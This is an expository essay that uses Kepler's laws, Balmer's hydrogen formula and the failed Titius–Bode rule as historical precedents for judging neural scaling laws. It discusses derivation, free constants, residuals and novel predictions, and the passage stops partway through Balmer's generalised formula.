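# Kepler's laws, the Balmer formula and the Titius–Bode rule as precedents for neural scaling laws

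## From a pattern in numbers to a law

An empirical regularity is a pattern found in data and stated as a formula when no theory exists from which to derive it. Many familiar laws of physics and chemistry began this way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists those of Kepler, Snell, Boyle, Hooke, Faraday, Ohm, Poiseuille and Planck, which scientists only later understood through deeper principles. The paper lists them because researchers who train neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal values) now have formulas of the same kind. These neural scaling laws relate a network's error to its size, the amount of data it learned from and the computation used to train it.

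Every law on that list succeeded, so the list can't show how often such patterns fail. Three older formulas, two that succeeded and one that failed, give a fairer idea of what can happen.

### Three formulas and what became of them

The German astronomer Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619. It relates the time T a planet takes to orbit the Sun to the semi-major axis a of its orbit, which is half the longest diameter of the ellipse and serves as the planet's distance from the Sun. With T in years and a in astronomical units (one unit is the mean distance between the Earth and the Sun), the law is T² = a³. Isaac Newton derived it from his theory of gravitation in 1687, with a small correction for the planet's mass.

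Hot hydrogen gives off visible light at only a few sharp wavelengths. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that the formula λ = B·m²/(m² − 4) reproduces them. Here λ is the wavelength, m is a whole number (3 for the longest wavelength, 4 for the next, and so on), and B is a length of about 364.6 nanometres that Balmer chose to fit the measurements. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived the formula, including the value of B, from a model of the atom.

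The Titius–Bode rule, which Johann Titius stated in 1766 and Johann Bode made famous a few years later, is d = 4 + n, where d is a planet's distance from the Sun on a scale where the Earth's is 10. The value of n is 0 for Mercury and 3 for Venus, and then doubles at each step (6, 12, 24 and so on). The rule fitted the planets then known to within a few per cent. The astrophysicist Koberlein (2012) recounts in *Pattern Recognition* that astronomers later found Uranus and then the small body Ceres close to the distances the rule predicted, but found Neptune far from its predicted distance. No accepted theory yields the rule.

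### What it means to derive a law

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of derivation in the mid-twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* traces its later development. For Nagel, deriving a law from a deeper theory means deducing it from that theory and some auxiliary assumptions about the situation. If the law contains a term that the theory lacks, the deduction also needs a "bridge law" to connect the two vocabularies. Boyle's law, for instance, is about the pressure of a gas, a quantity that does not appear in the mechanics of a single molecule. The bridge law states that pressure is the force per unit area from molecules striking the wall. Deduction preserves truth, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the law.

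Real derivations are rarely so clean, even in Nagel's own favourite example, Galileo's law of falling bodies. Under Galileo's law, a body near the ground falls with constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration depends on the distance from the Earth's centre, so it grows slightly as the body falls. The two contradict each other, so no valid argument leads from Newton's theory to Galileo's law as Galileo stated it. Newton's theory does imply something very close to it, with the acceleration changing by about three parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres.

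Kenneth Schaffner proposed a repair in 1967. On his account, the deeper theory yields a corrected version of the old law. The corrected version has to predict better than the old law in almost all cases, give numbers close to the old law's, and explain both why the old law was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. The last requirement matters most here, because it means that a derivation has to explain the residuals, which are the differences between a formula's values and the measured ones, as well as the fit. An empirical regularity is vindicated, then, when someone later derives it, exactly or approximately, from a deeper theory that also explains the deviations from it. Kepler's third law qualifies even though Newton's theory implies that it is strictly false.

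In 1956 John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim suggested a looser standard, under which a new theory reduces an old one if it accounts for every observation the old one accounted for, and does so more systematically. The oxygen theory of combustion meets this standard with respect to the phlogiston theory, which chemists rejected, so a new theory can meet it even when the old one was a mistake. By the same reasoning, a successful theory of how planets form would not vindicate the Titius–Bode rule merely by accounting for where the planets are. It would have to produce the doubling itself, at least roughly.

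Deriving a formula also shows where it should hold, which fitting alone cannot do. Newton's theory lets us calculate the height at which Galileo's law becomes too inaccurate to use, but an astronomer in 1845 had no comparable way to work out how far from the Sun the Titius–Bode rule could be trusted.

### Why a good fit is not enough

A free constant is a number in a formula that nothing fixes in advance, so the formula's author chooses it to fit the data. Balmer's B was a free constant in 1885. Free constants make a formula easier to fit, and with enough of them fitting becomes trivial. Astronomers knew of six planets in 1766, and a polynomial with six free constants can pass exactly through any six distances. But this fit does not help predict the distance of a seventh planet, because countless other curves pass through the same six points and then diverge.

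The quality of a fit means little unless one compares the number of free constants with the number of measurements. Rosenfeld's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), for example, includes a formula for the error of "pruned" networks, which are trained networks with some of their connections deleted. Rosenfeld fitted the formula, which has five free constants, to 4,301 networks that sort small photographs into classes. The residuals had a standard deviation of 5.8 per cent of the measured error. Repeating the same training with different random starting values alone changed the error by 3.4 per cent, so a good part of the residuals may be noise.

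Some of the remaining error is systematic. Light pruning often improves a network slightly, but Rosenfeld's formula is flat in that range. He left the discrepancy in because removing it would have required extra constants, and he wanted few constants, each with a clear meaning, as in a law of physics. This choice seems reasonable, since a systematic error shows that a formula is inexact, and Kepler's third law is inexact too.

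Counting a formula's constants doesn't account for the freedom to choose its shape. Someone who tries forty shapes and publishes the one that fits has used the data far more than the number of constants in the published formula suggests. The Titius–Bode rule shows a trace of this freedom. Its n is 3 for Venus and doubles with each step outward, so the same pattern would give Mercury 1.5, but the rule uses 0.

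The natural remedy is to test the formula on something its author did not use to find it. A consequence of a formula is a novel prediction if it played no part in finding the formula and someone checked it afterwards. The predicted fact may already be known. Astronomers had known about a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it, but many philosophers count it as novel because Einstein did not use it to build the theory.

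The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over how much weight novel predictions deserve from the nineteenth century onwards. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes thought it irrelevant whether the hypothesis or the data came first. He argued that people who state a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason accounts for any extra credibility the hypothesis has.

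A 1988 thought experiment by Patrick Maher illustrates how persuasive correct predictions are. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts heads on the next toss. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now predict the same result for the last toss, and the same 99 results are known. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more. Maher argues that this is because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method.

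Colin Howson uses an example to show that data can support a hypothesis built to fit them. Suppose someone repeatedly draws tickets from an urn of black and white ones, putting each back, and infers the share of black tickets in the urn from the share among the draws. The data support that hypothesis very well. But the example works because a background theory of repeated random draws is already in place and leaves only one number to estimate. For an empirical regularity, nobody has such a theory, and the shape of the formula is also in doubt. Fresh data are valuable here because they cannot have influenced the choice of shape.

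Whewell still claimed too much. The Titius–Bode rule fit two bodies discovered after Titius wrote it down, but it was wrong about the next planet.

### Power laws and the error of a neural network

Kepler's third law and the neural scaling laws are both power laws, relations of the form y = c·xᵏ in which c and the exponent k are constants. In a power law, multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. For example, if y = 8·x^(−0.301), each tenfold increase in x halves y, because 10^(−0.301) is about one half. So y is 8 at x = 1, 4 at x = 10, 2 at x = 100 and 1 at x = 1,000. In Kepler's law the exponent is 3/2, so a planet ten times as far from the Sun takes about 32 times as long to go around it.

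Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log c + k·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope k. A power law is therefore a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal factors. Many other curves also look straight on these axes over a short range, so a straight plot is stronger evidence of a power law when it spans many factors of ten.

For neural networks, the quantity on the vertical axis is usually the test loss, a trained network's average prediction error on data it was not trained on. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Its loss on each one is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. This is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The test loss is the average over a large body of unfamiliar text. It cannot fall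 to zero, because most sentences can continue in more than one way and even a perfect model would often be unsure which comes next.

A neural scaling law in its general form is

L = E + A·N^(−α)

where L is the test loss and N is the size of the network, counted in parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of size, data or computation removes. A sets the scale of the remaining, reducible part, and α is the scaling exponent, the power with which that reducible part falls as N grows. The amount of data or of computation can take the place of N. Within one family of network designs, Simon and colleagues report, these three quantities suffice to predict the final loss.

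E, A and α are free constants. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey of such formulas, researchers most commonly fit these constants with least squares or a similar numerical procedure. E is difficult to estimate because nobody observes it directly. An invented example with E = 1, A = 2, α = 0.301 and N in millions of parameters shows what can go wrong. The last column gives the forecast based on only the two smallest networks and the assumption that E is zero.

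| Parameters | Reducible part | Test loss | Forecast assuming E = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 million | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 million | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

The forecaster's formula fits both available measurements perfectly, but by the last row it predicts a loss lower than any network could reach. Real studies use far more than two networks, and Rosenfeld found the same shape, a power law that levels off towards a lower limit, in every case he tested. The example shows only how a wrong formula can fit small networks and fail on large ones.

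Why the loss follows a power law remains an open question. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) writes that the error falls as a power law over many orders of magnitude for unclear reasons, then proposes a theory to explain it. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) reports power laws in networks that estimate physical quantities, with exponents that depend on the quantity, and also leaves them largely unexplained. According to Simon and colleagues, none of the several candidate theories can reliably predict the exponents of realistic networks.

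Rosenfeld, who works on neural scaling laws, wrote that he wished to "graduate from Kepler's observations, to Newton's laws". Simon and colleagues argue that the predictability of the test loss strongly suggests a simple explanation still to be found. They may be right, but Koberlein writes that the Titius–Bode rule's strong agreement with the planets' distances would also seem to imply an underlying cause, and he ends by calling the rule a cautionary tale.

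Three historical cases are too few to give the odds that a regularity without a derivation will later be vindicated. They can still show which signs of its eventual success or failure were visible at the time, if we count only what astronomers knew of Kepler's third law before 1687, what physicists knew of Balmer's formula before 1913, and what anyone knew of the Titius–Bode rule before the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

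## How Kepler found his three laws

Kepler published his first two laws in 1609, in *Astronomia nova* (*New Astronomy*). The first is that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a point on the long diameter to one side of the centre. The second is that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves fastest when it is closest to the Sun. He published the third law, T² = a³, in 1619. All three depend on the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whom Kepler joined in 1600.

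### Tycho's observations

Tycho worked before the invention of the telescope, sighting stars and planets by eye along large sextants and quadrants. He measured their positions as angles on the sky, which are given here in arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide. According to *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017), many of Tycho's star positions were accurate to about 1 arcminute, some twenty times better than those of his predecessors. One arcminute is close to the limit of the human eye. However, about 15 per cent of the positions in the version of his star catalogue that Kepler printed are off by more than 10 arcminutes, apparently because of mistakes in calculating or copying.

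Observers at Kassel in Germany measured the positions of stars as accurately as Tycho did, but Tycho also tracked the planets for some twenty years, which gave Kepler a long series of Mars positions. The lecture notes in Tufts University's *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014) put the uncertainty of those positions at 2 arcminutes or more. Existing predictions were much less accurate. The standard tables of the time, based on Copernicus's theory, misplaced Mars by almost 5 degrees in August 1593.

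### The misfit of eight arcminutes

Kepler wrote *Astronomia nova* as if he were recounting his research in order, including the false starts. The historian James Voelkel has shown from the manuscripts that the research actually went differently, but the argument in the book is the one other astronomers could have checked.

Kepler started with a type of model that went back to Ptolemy in the second century. In it, Mars moves on a circle, the Sun sits off centre, and the planet's speed varies so that its motion would look steady from a third point, called the equant. Kepler had four constants to fit: the direction of the line through the Sun, the centre and the equant; the distances of the Sun and the equant from the centre; and the time at which Mars is farthest from the Sun. He fitted them to four oppositions, the moments when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, so that Mars lies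 in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun. He had no way to solve the equations directly and needed about seventy rounds of trial and error.

He then tested the model on eight other oppositions that he had not used to build it. The average discrepancy was about 50 arcseconds, and the largest was 2 arcminutes 12 arcseconds. The model had four free constants and fitted to within the accuracy of the data.

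The fitted model was still wrong. Oppositions give only the direction of Mars from the Sun, but Kepler could also triangulate its distance from observations at other times. These distances implied that the centre of the circle was about midway between the Sun and the equant, whereas the fitted model had it a little more than six tenths of the way from the Sun to the equant. When he moved the centre to the midpoint, the predicted directions were off by as much as 8 arcminutes.

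Eight arcminutes is about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Astronomers before Tycho worked to an accuracy of about 10 arcminutes, so the corrected circle would have matched their data to within the error. Kepler knew that Tycho's errors were much smaller than 8 arcminutes, and he concluded that the circle, the equant or both were wrong. The eight extra oppositions had not revealed the problem because they were the same kind of data as the first four, and Kepler found it only when he tested a different quantity, distance.

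### The area law and the ellipse

Kepler first dropped the equant, because he could not see how an empty point in space could govern a planet's speed. He thought the Sun might push the planet along, and push it harder when the planet was closer. So he proposed that a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun.

Before he could apply this to Mars, Kepler had to know how the Earth moves, since Mars was observed from it. He took observations of Mars 687 days apart, which is one Martian year. Mars returns to the same place in that time but the Earth does not, so he could use Mars as a fixed mark to triangulate the Earth's position. He found that the Sun was offset from the centre of the Earth's orbit by 0.015 to 0.025 of the radius, depending on the observations, and settled on 0.018, half of Tycho's value. Gingerich (2019) explains that this correction removed the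 worst errors in the predicted positions of Mars, because Mars's apparent position depends on the Earth's position. Kepler also measured from the Sun, whereas earlier astronomers had measured from the centre of the Earth's orbit. According to the Tufts University notes, the two changes together cut the errors for Mars from more than 4 degrees to a few arcminutes, before Kepler had introduced an ellipse.

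Kepler first used the area law as a shortcut. To calculate how long a planet takes to cover a stretch of its orbit under the inverse-distance rule, he had to divide the orbit into one-degree arcs and add up their distances from the Sun. He noticed that he could substitute the area between the Sun and the arc for this sum. For the Earth's orbit, the shortcut agreed with Tycho's theory to within 34 arcseconds, so he used it. He described the method as imperfect in the chapter's heading.

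When Kepler combined the area law with a circular orbit, his predicted positions for Mars were again off by about 8 arcminutes, ahead of the planet in one part of the orbit and behind it in another. Triangulated distances showed that the real orbit runs inside the circle at the sides, but they were too rough to give its exact shape. Kepler tried an egg-shaped curve, which he approximated with an ellipse to make the calculation manageable. This gave errors of almost the same size in the opposite direction. The true orbit therefore had to lie about halfway between the circle and this ellipse. The curve halfway between them is another ellipse, only 0.43 per cent narrower than it is long. Kepler checked it against 28 of Tycho's observations. The average discrepancy was under 3 arcminutes and the largest under 6.

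Kepler had strong evidence that Mars's orbit was some sort of oval, so Newton's later remark that he had only guessed the ellipse seems unfair in that case. But the step from an oval to an ellipse relied on the area law, whose main support was that it led to an ellipse that matched the observations. The evidence for the other planets was weaker still. Their orbits are either so nearly circular or so hard to observe that Tycho's data could not distinguish an ellipse from an off-centre circle, and Kepler assumed that these planets behaved like Mars.

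### The third law in numbers

Kepler had been looking since 1596 for a relation between the planets' speeds and the sizes of their orbits. He dated his success to 8 March 1618, when he was finishing *Harmonice mundi* (*The Harmony of the World*), a book largely about musical ratios in the planets' motions. He called the new law "absolutely certain and exact" (English translation quoted in Tufts University's *Kepler’s Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables*, 2014). He did not set out the evidence for it, but a reader could check it using numbers elsewhere in the book.

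The table shows the results of that check, using Kepler's distances rounded to three decimals. The last column gives the residual in a³ as a percentage of T².

| Planet | Distance a (AU) | Period T (years) | a³ | T² | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.2408 | 0.0584 | 0.0580 | +0.7% |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.6152 | 0.3795 | 0.3785 | +0.3% |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.0000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 (sets the units) |
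| Mars | 1.524 | 1.8808 | 3.540 | 3.538 | +0.1% |
| Jupiter | 5.200 | 11.862 | 140.6 | 140.7 | −0.1% |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.457 | 860.1 | 867.7 | −0.9% |

From Mercury to Saturn, a³ grows by a factor of more than 14,000, yet it differs from T² by less than 1 per cent for every planet. Cubing a distance triples any small percentage error in it. According to the Tufts University notes, Kepler's distances differed from modern values by 0.25 per cent for Mercury, 0.38 per cent for Saturn and 0.11 per cent or less for the rest, enough to account for nearly all of the mismatch between a³ and T². Kepler could not have known that these errors were responsible. He could have attributed the mismatches for Mercury and Saturn to the difficulty of measuring those planets, but the one for Venus might have worried him.

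The formula T² = a³ has two fitted constants. One is the scale, which is hidden because periods are measured in Earth years and distances in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. The other is the exponent, which Kepler found by searching, without a theory that fixed it. Fitting two constants to six planets leaves four planets as checks. The exponent is also suspiciously simple. Strassler (2022), in *Breakthrough! Do-it-Yourself Astronomy Pays Off*, points out that plotting the planets' distances against their periods on logarithmic axes could have given a line of any slope, and the slope is 2/3. Kepler's figures for Mercury and Saturn alone give an exponent of 1.502 for period against distance, compared with 3/2 in the law.

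A planet's distance from the Sun on an ellipse could also mean the smallest, the largest or an average, and Kepler had to find out that the semi-major axis works. The choice matters most for Mercury, whose orbit is the most elongated of the six. If one uses its distance averaged over time, the cube of that distance exceeds T² by about 6 per cent.

Kepler also had a physical explanation, but it was wrong. He thought that a magnetic influence from the rotating Sun pushes the planets around, and that it weakens in proportion to distance. A planet twice as far out would then have twice as far to travel with half the push, so its period should grow as a², faster than the observed a^(3/2). To get the right exponent, he had to suppose that the planets' density falls with distance as 1/√a, which would make Saturn about a third as dense as the Earth. Nobody could measure a planet's density at the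 time, so he had only replaced one unexplained relation with another.

### The nested solids

Kepler's first book, *Mysterium cosmographicum* (*The Secret of the Universe*, 1596), contains a different regularity. There are exactly five regular solids, shapes whose faces are identical regular polygons. Each fits between two spheres, one passing through its corners and one touching its faces, and geometry fixes the ratio of the spheres' radii. The six planets known at the time had five gaps between them, and Kepler put one solid in each gap. He thought this explained both the number of planets and their distances from the Sun.

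*Planets and Platonic solids* (Cook, 2018) compares the ratios of the solids with those of the planets. In the table below, each solid lies between the planet in its row and the next planet inward. The predicted distances are calculated from the solids' ratios, starting from the Earth's distance. Cook's measured distances are averages over time, so they differ a little from the semi-major axes used for the third law.

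| Planet | Solid | Ratio from the solid | Measured ratio | Predicted distance (AU) | Measured distance (AU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | cube | 1.73 | 1.83 | 6.54 | 9.55 |
| Jupiter | tetrahedron | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.78 | 5.21 |
| Mars | dodecahedron | 1.26 | 1.53 | 1.26 | 1.53 |
| Earth | icosahedron | 1.26 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Venus | octahedron | 1.73 | 1.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Mercury | | | | 0.46 | 0.40 |

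This is slightly unfair to Kepler, who made each sphere thick enough to include the planet's nearest and farthest distances from the Sun. With modern distances, the thicker spheres reduce the errors in the five ratios to between about 1 and 13 per cent, which is still much larger than the errors in the third law.

The solids have no free constants, which is fewer than the third law has, but Kepler could choose their order. Five solids can go into five gaps in 120 ways. The cube and the octahedron have the same ratio of outer to inner sphere radius, as do the dodecahedron and the icosahedron, so the 120 arrangements give only 30 different sets of distances. Some of the fit comes from being able to choose among these 30 sets.

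Kepler knew in 1596 that the solids did not fit the planets' distances exactly, and he suspected Copernicus's distances rather than his own idea. He went to Tycho partly to get better ones. These did not remove the mismatch, and in *Harmonice mundi* he explained it with another pattern, arguing that God had departed from the exact solids so that the planets' fastest and slowest speeds would form musical harmonies. He never gave up the idea of the solids. ThatsMaths' *Kepler’s Magnificent Mysterium Cosmographicum* (2016) notes that he issued a revised edition of *Mysterium Cosmographicum* in 1621, two years after he published the third law.

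Kepler produced both the model of nested solids and the third law out of his faith in a mathematical creation, and he believed in both. A contemporary could not have judged from his motives or his confidence which one to trust. Checking the residuals would have helped, and so would asking where else each formula could apply. The solids model covered six particular planets and ruled out a seventh. The third law relates the period of any orbit to its size, so it could be tested on other orbiting bodies.

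### The moons of Jupiter and Saturn

Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter in 1610. In a part of his textbook published in 1620, Kepler applied the third law to them, using the astronomer Simon Marius's figures, and found that it held to within about 30 per cent.

That is a loose fit, but the test could still distinguish the third law from simple proportionality. Callisto, the outermost of the four moons, takes 9.4 times as long to orbit Jupiter as Io, the innermost. If period were proportional to distance, Callisto would be 9.4 times as far out. Under the third law it should be 4.5 times as far out, and modern measurements agree. Jupiter's moons follow the same exponent as the planets, but with a different constant. In years and astronomical units, a³ for the moons is about a thousandth of T². Each central body needs its own constant, so a system with a single moon can't test the law.

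For this reason Saturn was little help before Newton's *Principia* of 1687. Christiaan Huygens found its largest moon, Titan, in the mid-1650s, and no others were known until Giovanni Cassini discovered four more between 1671 and 1684. The Earth has just one moon, and its motion fit the other two laws poorly. Kepler could account for it only by adding corrections, which he attributed to the Sun and the Earth both acting on the Moon. By contrast, *Pressing Issues in Astronomy in 1679* (Smith, 2014) describes Jupiter's moons as remarkably well behaved.

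### What astronomers accepted before 1687

Few writers mentioned Kepler's laws before about 1630, but most leading astronomers in France had accepted elliptical orbits before 1645, and most in England by about 1655. *Kepler's Laws of Planetary Motion*, a survey of the years 1609 to 1666, disputes historians' earlier view that astronomers had largely ignored the laws until the *Principia*.

Astronomers had good practical reasons to accept Kepler's laws. His *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627 predicted planetary positions between ten and a hundred times more accurately than anything earlier. He also predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi observed the crossing from Paris, a year after Kepler's death. The argument of *Astronomia nova* itself seems to have persuaded few people, and hardly anyone worked through it.

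The area law did less well, mostly because it was a nuisance to use. To find where a planet is at a given time, an astronomer has to solve the equation

M = E − e·sin E

for the angle E, which fixes the planet's place on the ellipse. M is the fraction of the period that has passed since the planet was closest to the Sun, written as an angle, and e is the eccentricity, which measures how elongated the ellipse is. No simple formula gives E, so the astronomer has to guess, check and correct, over and over.

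Many preferred to bring back the equant. The simplest rival rule was that a planet moves at a constant angular speed as seen from the empty focus of its ellipse, the one without the Sun. This rule is easy to calculate with, and for an orbit of eccentricity e it differs from the area law by at most about e²/4 radians, which is a quarter of an arcminute for the Earth and about 7 arcminutes for Mars. To deal with Mars, Ismaël Boulliau in France added a correction. Vincent Wing in England let the equant oscillate about the empty focus, and Nicolaus Mercator devised a geometric construction. Thoren (1974) reports that two historians independently found equant theories in place of the area law in English astronomy around 1670.

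According to the Tufts University lecture notes *Huygens and the Beginnings of Rational Mechanics* (2014), the rival rules more or less matched the accuracy of the *Rudolphine Tables*, about 4 arcminutes for Mars with occasional exceptions. But Smith cites calculations by Gingerich from the 1980s that give errors of up to 20 arcminutes in the Mars positions of Thomas Streete, who used Boulliau's rule, and of well over 10 in those of Wing and others. No such comparison was in print in their time. Mercator did show that any rule for placing Mars on an ellipse has to come close to the area law to be as accurate as Kepler's. The rival rules fitted because they approximated the area law, but nobody could tell from the fit alone which rule was the approximation.

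At least six writers had stated the third law correctly by 1666, but very few used it. A planet's period is much easier to measure than its distance, so an astronomer who trusted the law could calculate the distance from the period and ignore the measured value. The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks did this in the 1630s, and Streete followed him in 1661. Horrocks was right to trust the law, because Kepler's distance for Venus was 0.11 per cent too large, which also explains the planet's residual in the table. Streete's positions for Venus were far better than those of his rivals. Smith gives Horrocks much of the credit for this, though Venus also has the most nearly circular orbit of the six planets and is the easiest to predict.

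Smith counts seven versions of orbital theory in circulation in 1679. All seven used the ellipse, but they had five different ways of calculating a planet's position on it, and only Horrocks's and Streete's calculated distances from the third law. None could account for the motions of Jupiter and Saturn. Kepler had noticed by 1625 that these planets' orbits were slowly changing, and suspected that the planets were disturbing one another.

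## The hydrogen spectrum from Stoney's harmonics to Rydberg's constant

Nineteenth-century physicists looked for musical harmonies in light, as Kepler had in the motions of the planets. A plucked string vibrates at a lowest frequency, called its fundamental, and at whole-number multiples of that frequency, called harmonics. If the molecules of a glowing gas vibrated like strings, the frequencies of their light would be whole-number multiples of some fundamental.

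Hydrogen was a good place to look because it has only four prominent lines in the visible range, named Hα, Hβ, Hγ and Hδ from red to violet. Spectroscopists measured their wavelengths in ångströms (Å), ten of which make a nanometre. The frequency of light is inversely proportional to its wavelength, so a line with half the wavelength has twice the frequency.

### Stoney's harmonics

In 1871 the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney noticed that the frequencies of Hα, Hβ and Hδ are in the ratio 20:27:32. He took them for the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of a single vibration with a wavelength of about 0.0131 millimetres, as the chemist Hartley reports in *On Homologous Spectra* (1883). The ratio is nearly exact. In the measurements of the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström, 20 times the wavelength of Hα is 131,242 Å, 27 times that of Hβ is 131,240 Å, and 32 times that of Hδ is 131,238 Å.

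By a rough calculation, the odds of finding such a good match by luck were about 1 in 3,000. If Hα is the 20th harmonic, Ångström's wavelengths put Hβ at 27.0004 and Hδ at 32.0009. A line at a random position falls within 0.001 of a whole number one time in 500, so two lines both do so one time in 250,000. Stoney could have tried any number from 1 to 20 for Hα, and any three of the four lines, which makes about 80 attempts and raises the odds to about 80 in 250,000.

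But Hγ doesn't fit, because it falls at 30.24 on the same scale. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why hydrogen should produce these three harmonics and none of the ones in between.

Elements with more lines offer far more chances for accidental matches. Hartley put the number of recognisable lines in iron's spectrum at about 1,200, which makes about 720,000 pairs. About 1,500 different fractions between 1/2 and 1 have no numerator or denominator above 100, so the ratio of any two frequencies is bound to be close to one of them.

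The physicist Arthur Schuster addressed this problem in 1881. He used a null model, calculating how many near-matches to whole-number ratios would occur if an element's lines fell at random, and compared this with the number in real spectra, including iron's. On the whole, the real spectra matched harmonic ratios no better than random lines would. Schuster still suspected that some undiscovered law produced harmonic ratios in special cases.

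Balmer's formula, λ = B·m²/(m² − 4), is such a law. It makes a line's frequency proportional to 1 − 4/m², which is 5/9 for Hα (m = 3), 3/4 for Hβ (m = 4), 21/25 for Hγ (m = 5) and 8/9 for Hδ (m = 6). Multiplying these by 36 gives 20, 27, 30.24 and 32. Stoney's numbers were therefore right, and not by accident, but they had nothing to do with overtones. Hα, Hβ and Hδ give whole numbers only because their denominators, 9 and 4, divide 36, which Hγ's 25 does not. A defender of the harmonics could have kept all four lines by calling them the 500th, 675th, 756th and 800th, but with numbers that large almost any set of lines would fit.

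Some spectroscopists kept looking for harmonics after 1881. In 1883, Hartley thought it evident that the lines of magnesium, zinc and cadmium had a harmonic relation. In *On a New Law Connecting the Periods of Molecular Vibrations* (1896), Schuster wrote that the search for harmonics had failed and that Balmer had opened a more promising line of research.

### Balmer's note of 1885

In *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), Balmer looked for a common factor that would turn Ångström's four wavelengths into simple fractions, without proposing a theory of vibrations. He found that dividing the wavelengths by 3,645.6 Å gives 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. Multiplying the top and bottom of 4/3 and 9/8 by 4 reveals a series: 9/5, 16/12, 25/21 and 36/32. The numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator.

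| Line | m | Fraction | Formula (Å) | Ångström's value (Å) | Measured minus formula (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hα | 3 | 9/5 | 6,562.08 | 6,562.10 | +0.02 |
| Hβ | 4 | 16/12 | 4,860.8 | 4,860.74 | −0.06 |
| Hγ | 5 | 25/21 | 4,340.0 | 4,340.1 | +0.1 |
| Hδ | 6 | 36/32 | 4,101.3 | 4,101.2 | −0.1 |

The residuals are at most 1 part in 40,000, which Balmer thought was probably within Ångström's measurement errors. The formula fits four lines with one free constant, but this is weaker evidence than three independent checks would be, because Balmer worked out the shape of the formula gradually, already knowing all four lines.

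The next line, for m = 7, was a better test. The formula puts it at 3,969.65 Å, at the violet edge of the visible range and next to a strong calcium line. Balmer had never heard of a hydrogen line there. He assumed that either the gas had been at the wrong temperature to emit it or the formula did not hold in general. When he told Eduard Hagenbach, a Basel physicist who had encouraged him to work on the problem, Hagenbach told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had already measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet. Huggins had found his in the light of white stars. Hagenbach compared the measurements with the formula himself. The table below includes modern values, which neither man had.

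| m | Formula (Å) | Vogel (Å) | Huggins, stars (Å) | Modern value (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3,969.7 | 3,969 | | 3,970.1 |
| 8 | 3,888.6 | 3,887 | 3,887.5 | 3,889.1 |
| 9 | 3,835.0 | 3,834 | 3,834 | 3,835.4 |
| 10 | 3,797.5 | 3,795 | 3,795 | 3,797.9 |
| 11 | 3,770.2 | 3,769 | 3,767.5 | 3,770.6 |

These count as novel predictions, since Balmer had not used the measurements. But all nine of Vogel's and Huggins's values are lower than the formula's, by up to 2.7 Å, so the formula fits them much less well than it fits the visible lines. One-sided residuals can mean that a formula is starting to fail.

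Balmer pointed out that spectroscopists disagreed even about the visible lines, with values for Hα spanning about 6 Å. Lowering the constant to 3,645 would remove part of the mismatch but would still leave Huggins's last line about 2 Å too low. Balmer did not insist that the formula was exact, and wrote that only observation could decide whether some other relation gradually replaced it further along the series. The modern values show that the measurements were at fault. Unlike Kepler, who knew how small Tycho's errors were, Balmer could not be sure how accurate Vogel's and Huggins's measurements were.

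He also calculated wavelengths up to m = 17, and noted that the lines must get closer together as they approach 3,645.6 Å, without passing it. Schuster reports that observers had followed the series to m = 15 by 1896. Norton recounts in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that by 1913 they had found 33 of its lines in the spectra of stars and other celestial bodies.

Balmer did not claim that his formula covered hydrogen's second spectrum, a large set of lines that the gas gives off under some conditions. He could find no connection between those lines and his formula. They come from hydrogen molecules, while the Balmer lines come from single atoms, but nobody knew that in 1885.

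### Where Balmer's own generalisation fails

Balmer suspected that the 4 in his formula was really 2², and that other whole numbers could take the place of the 2. His general formula was

λ = B·m²/(m² − n²)

with n = 2 for the lines he had fitted. He evidently meant B to stay the same for every n. He remarked that the series for n = 2 includes all the lines of the series for n = 1, which is true only if they share the same constant.

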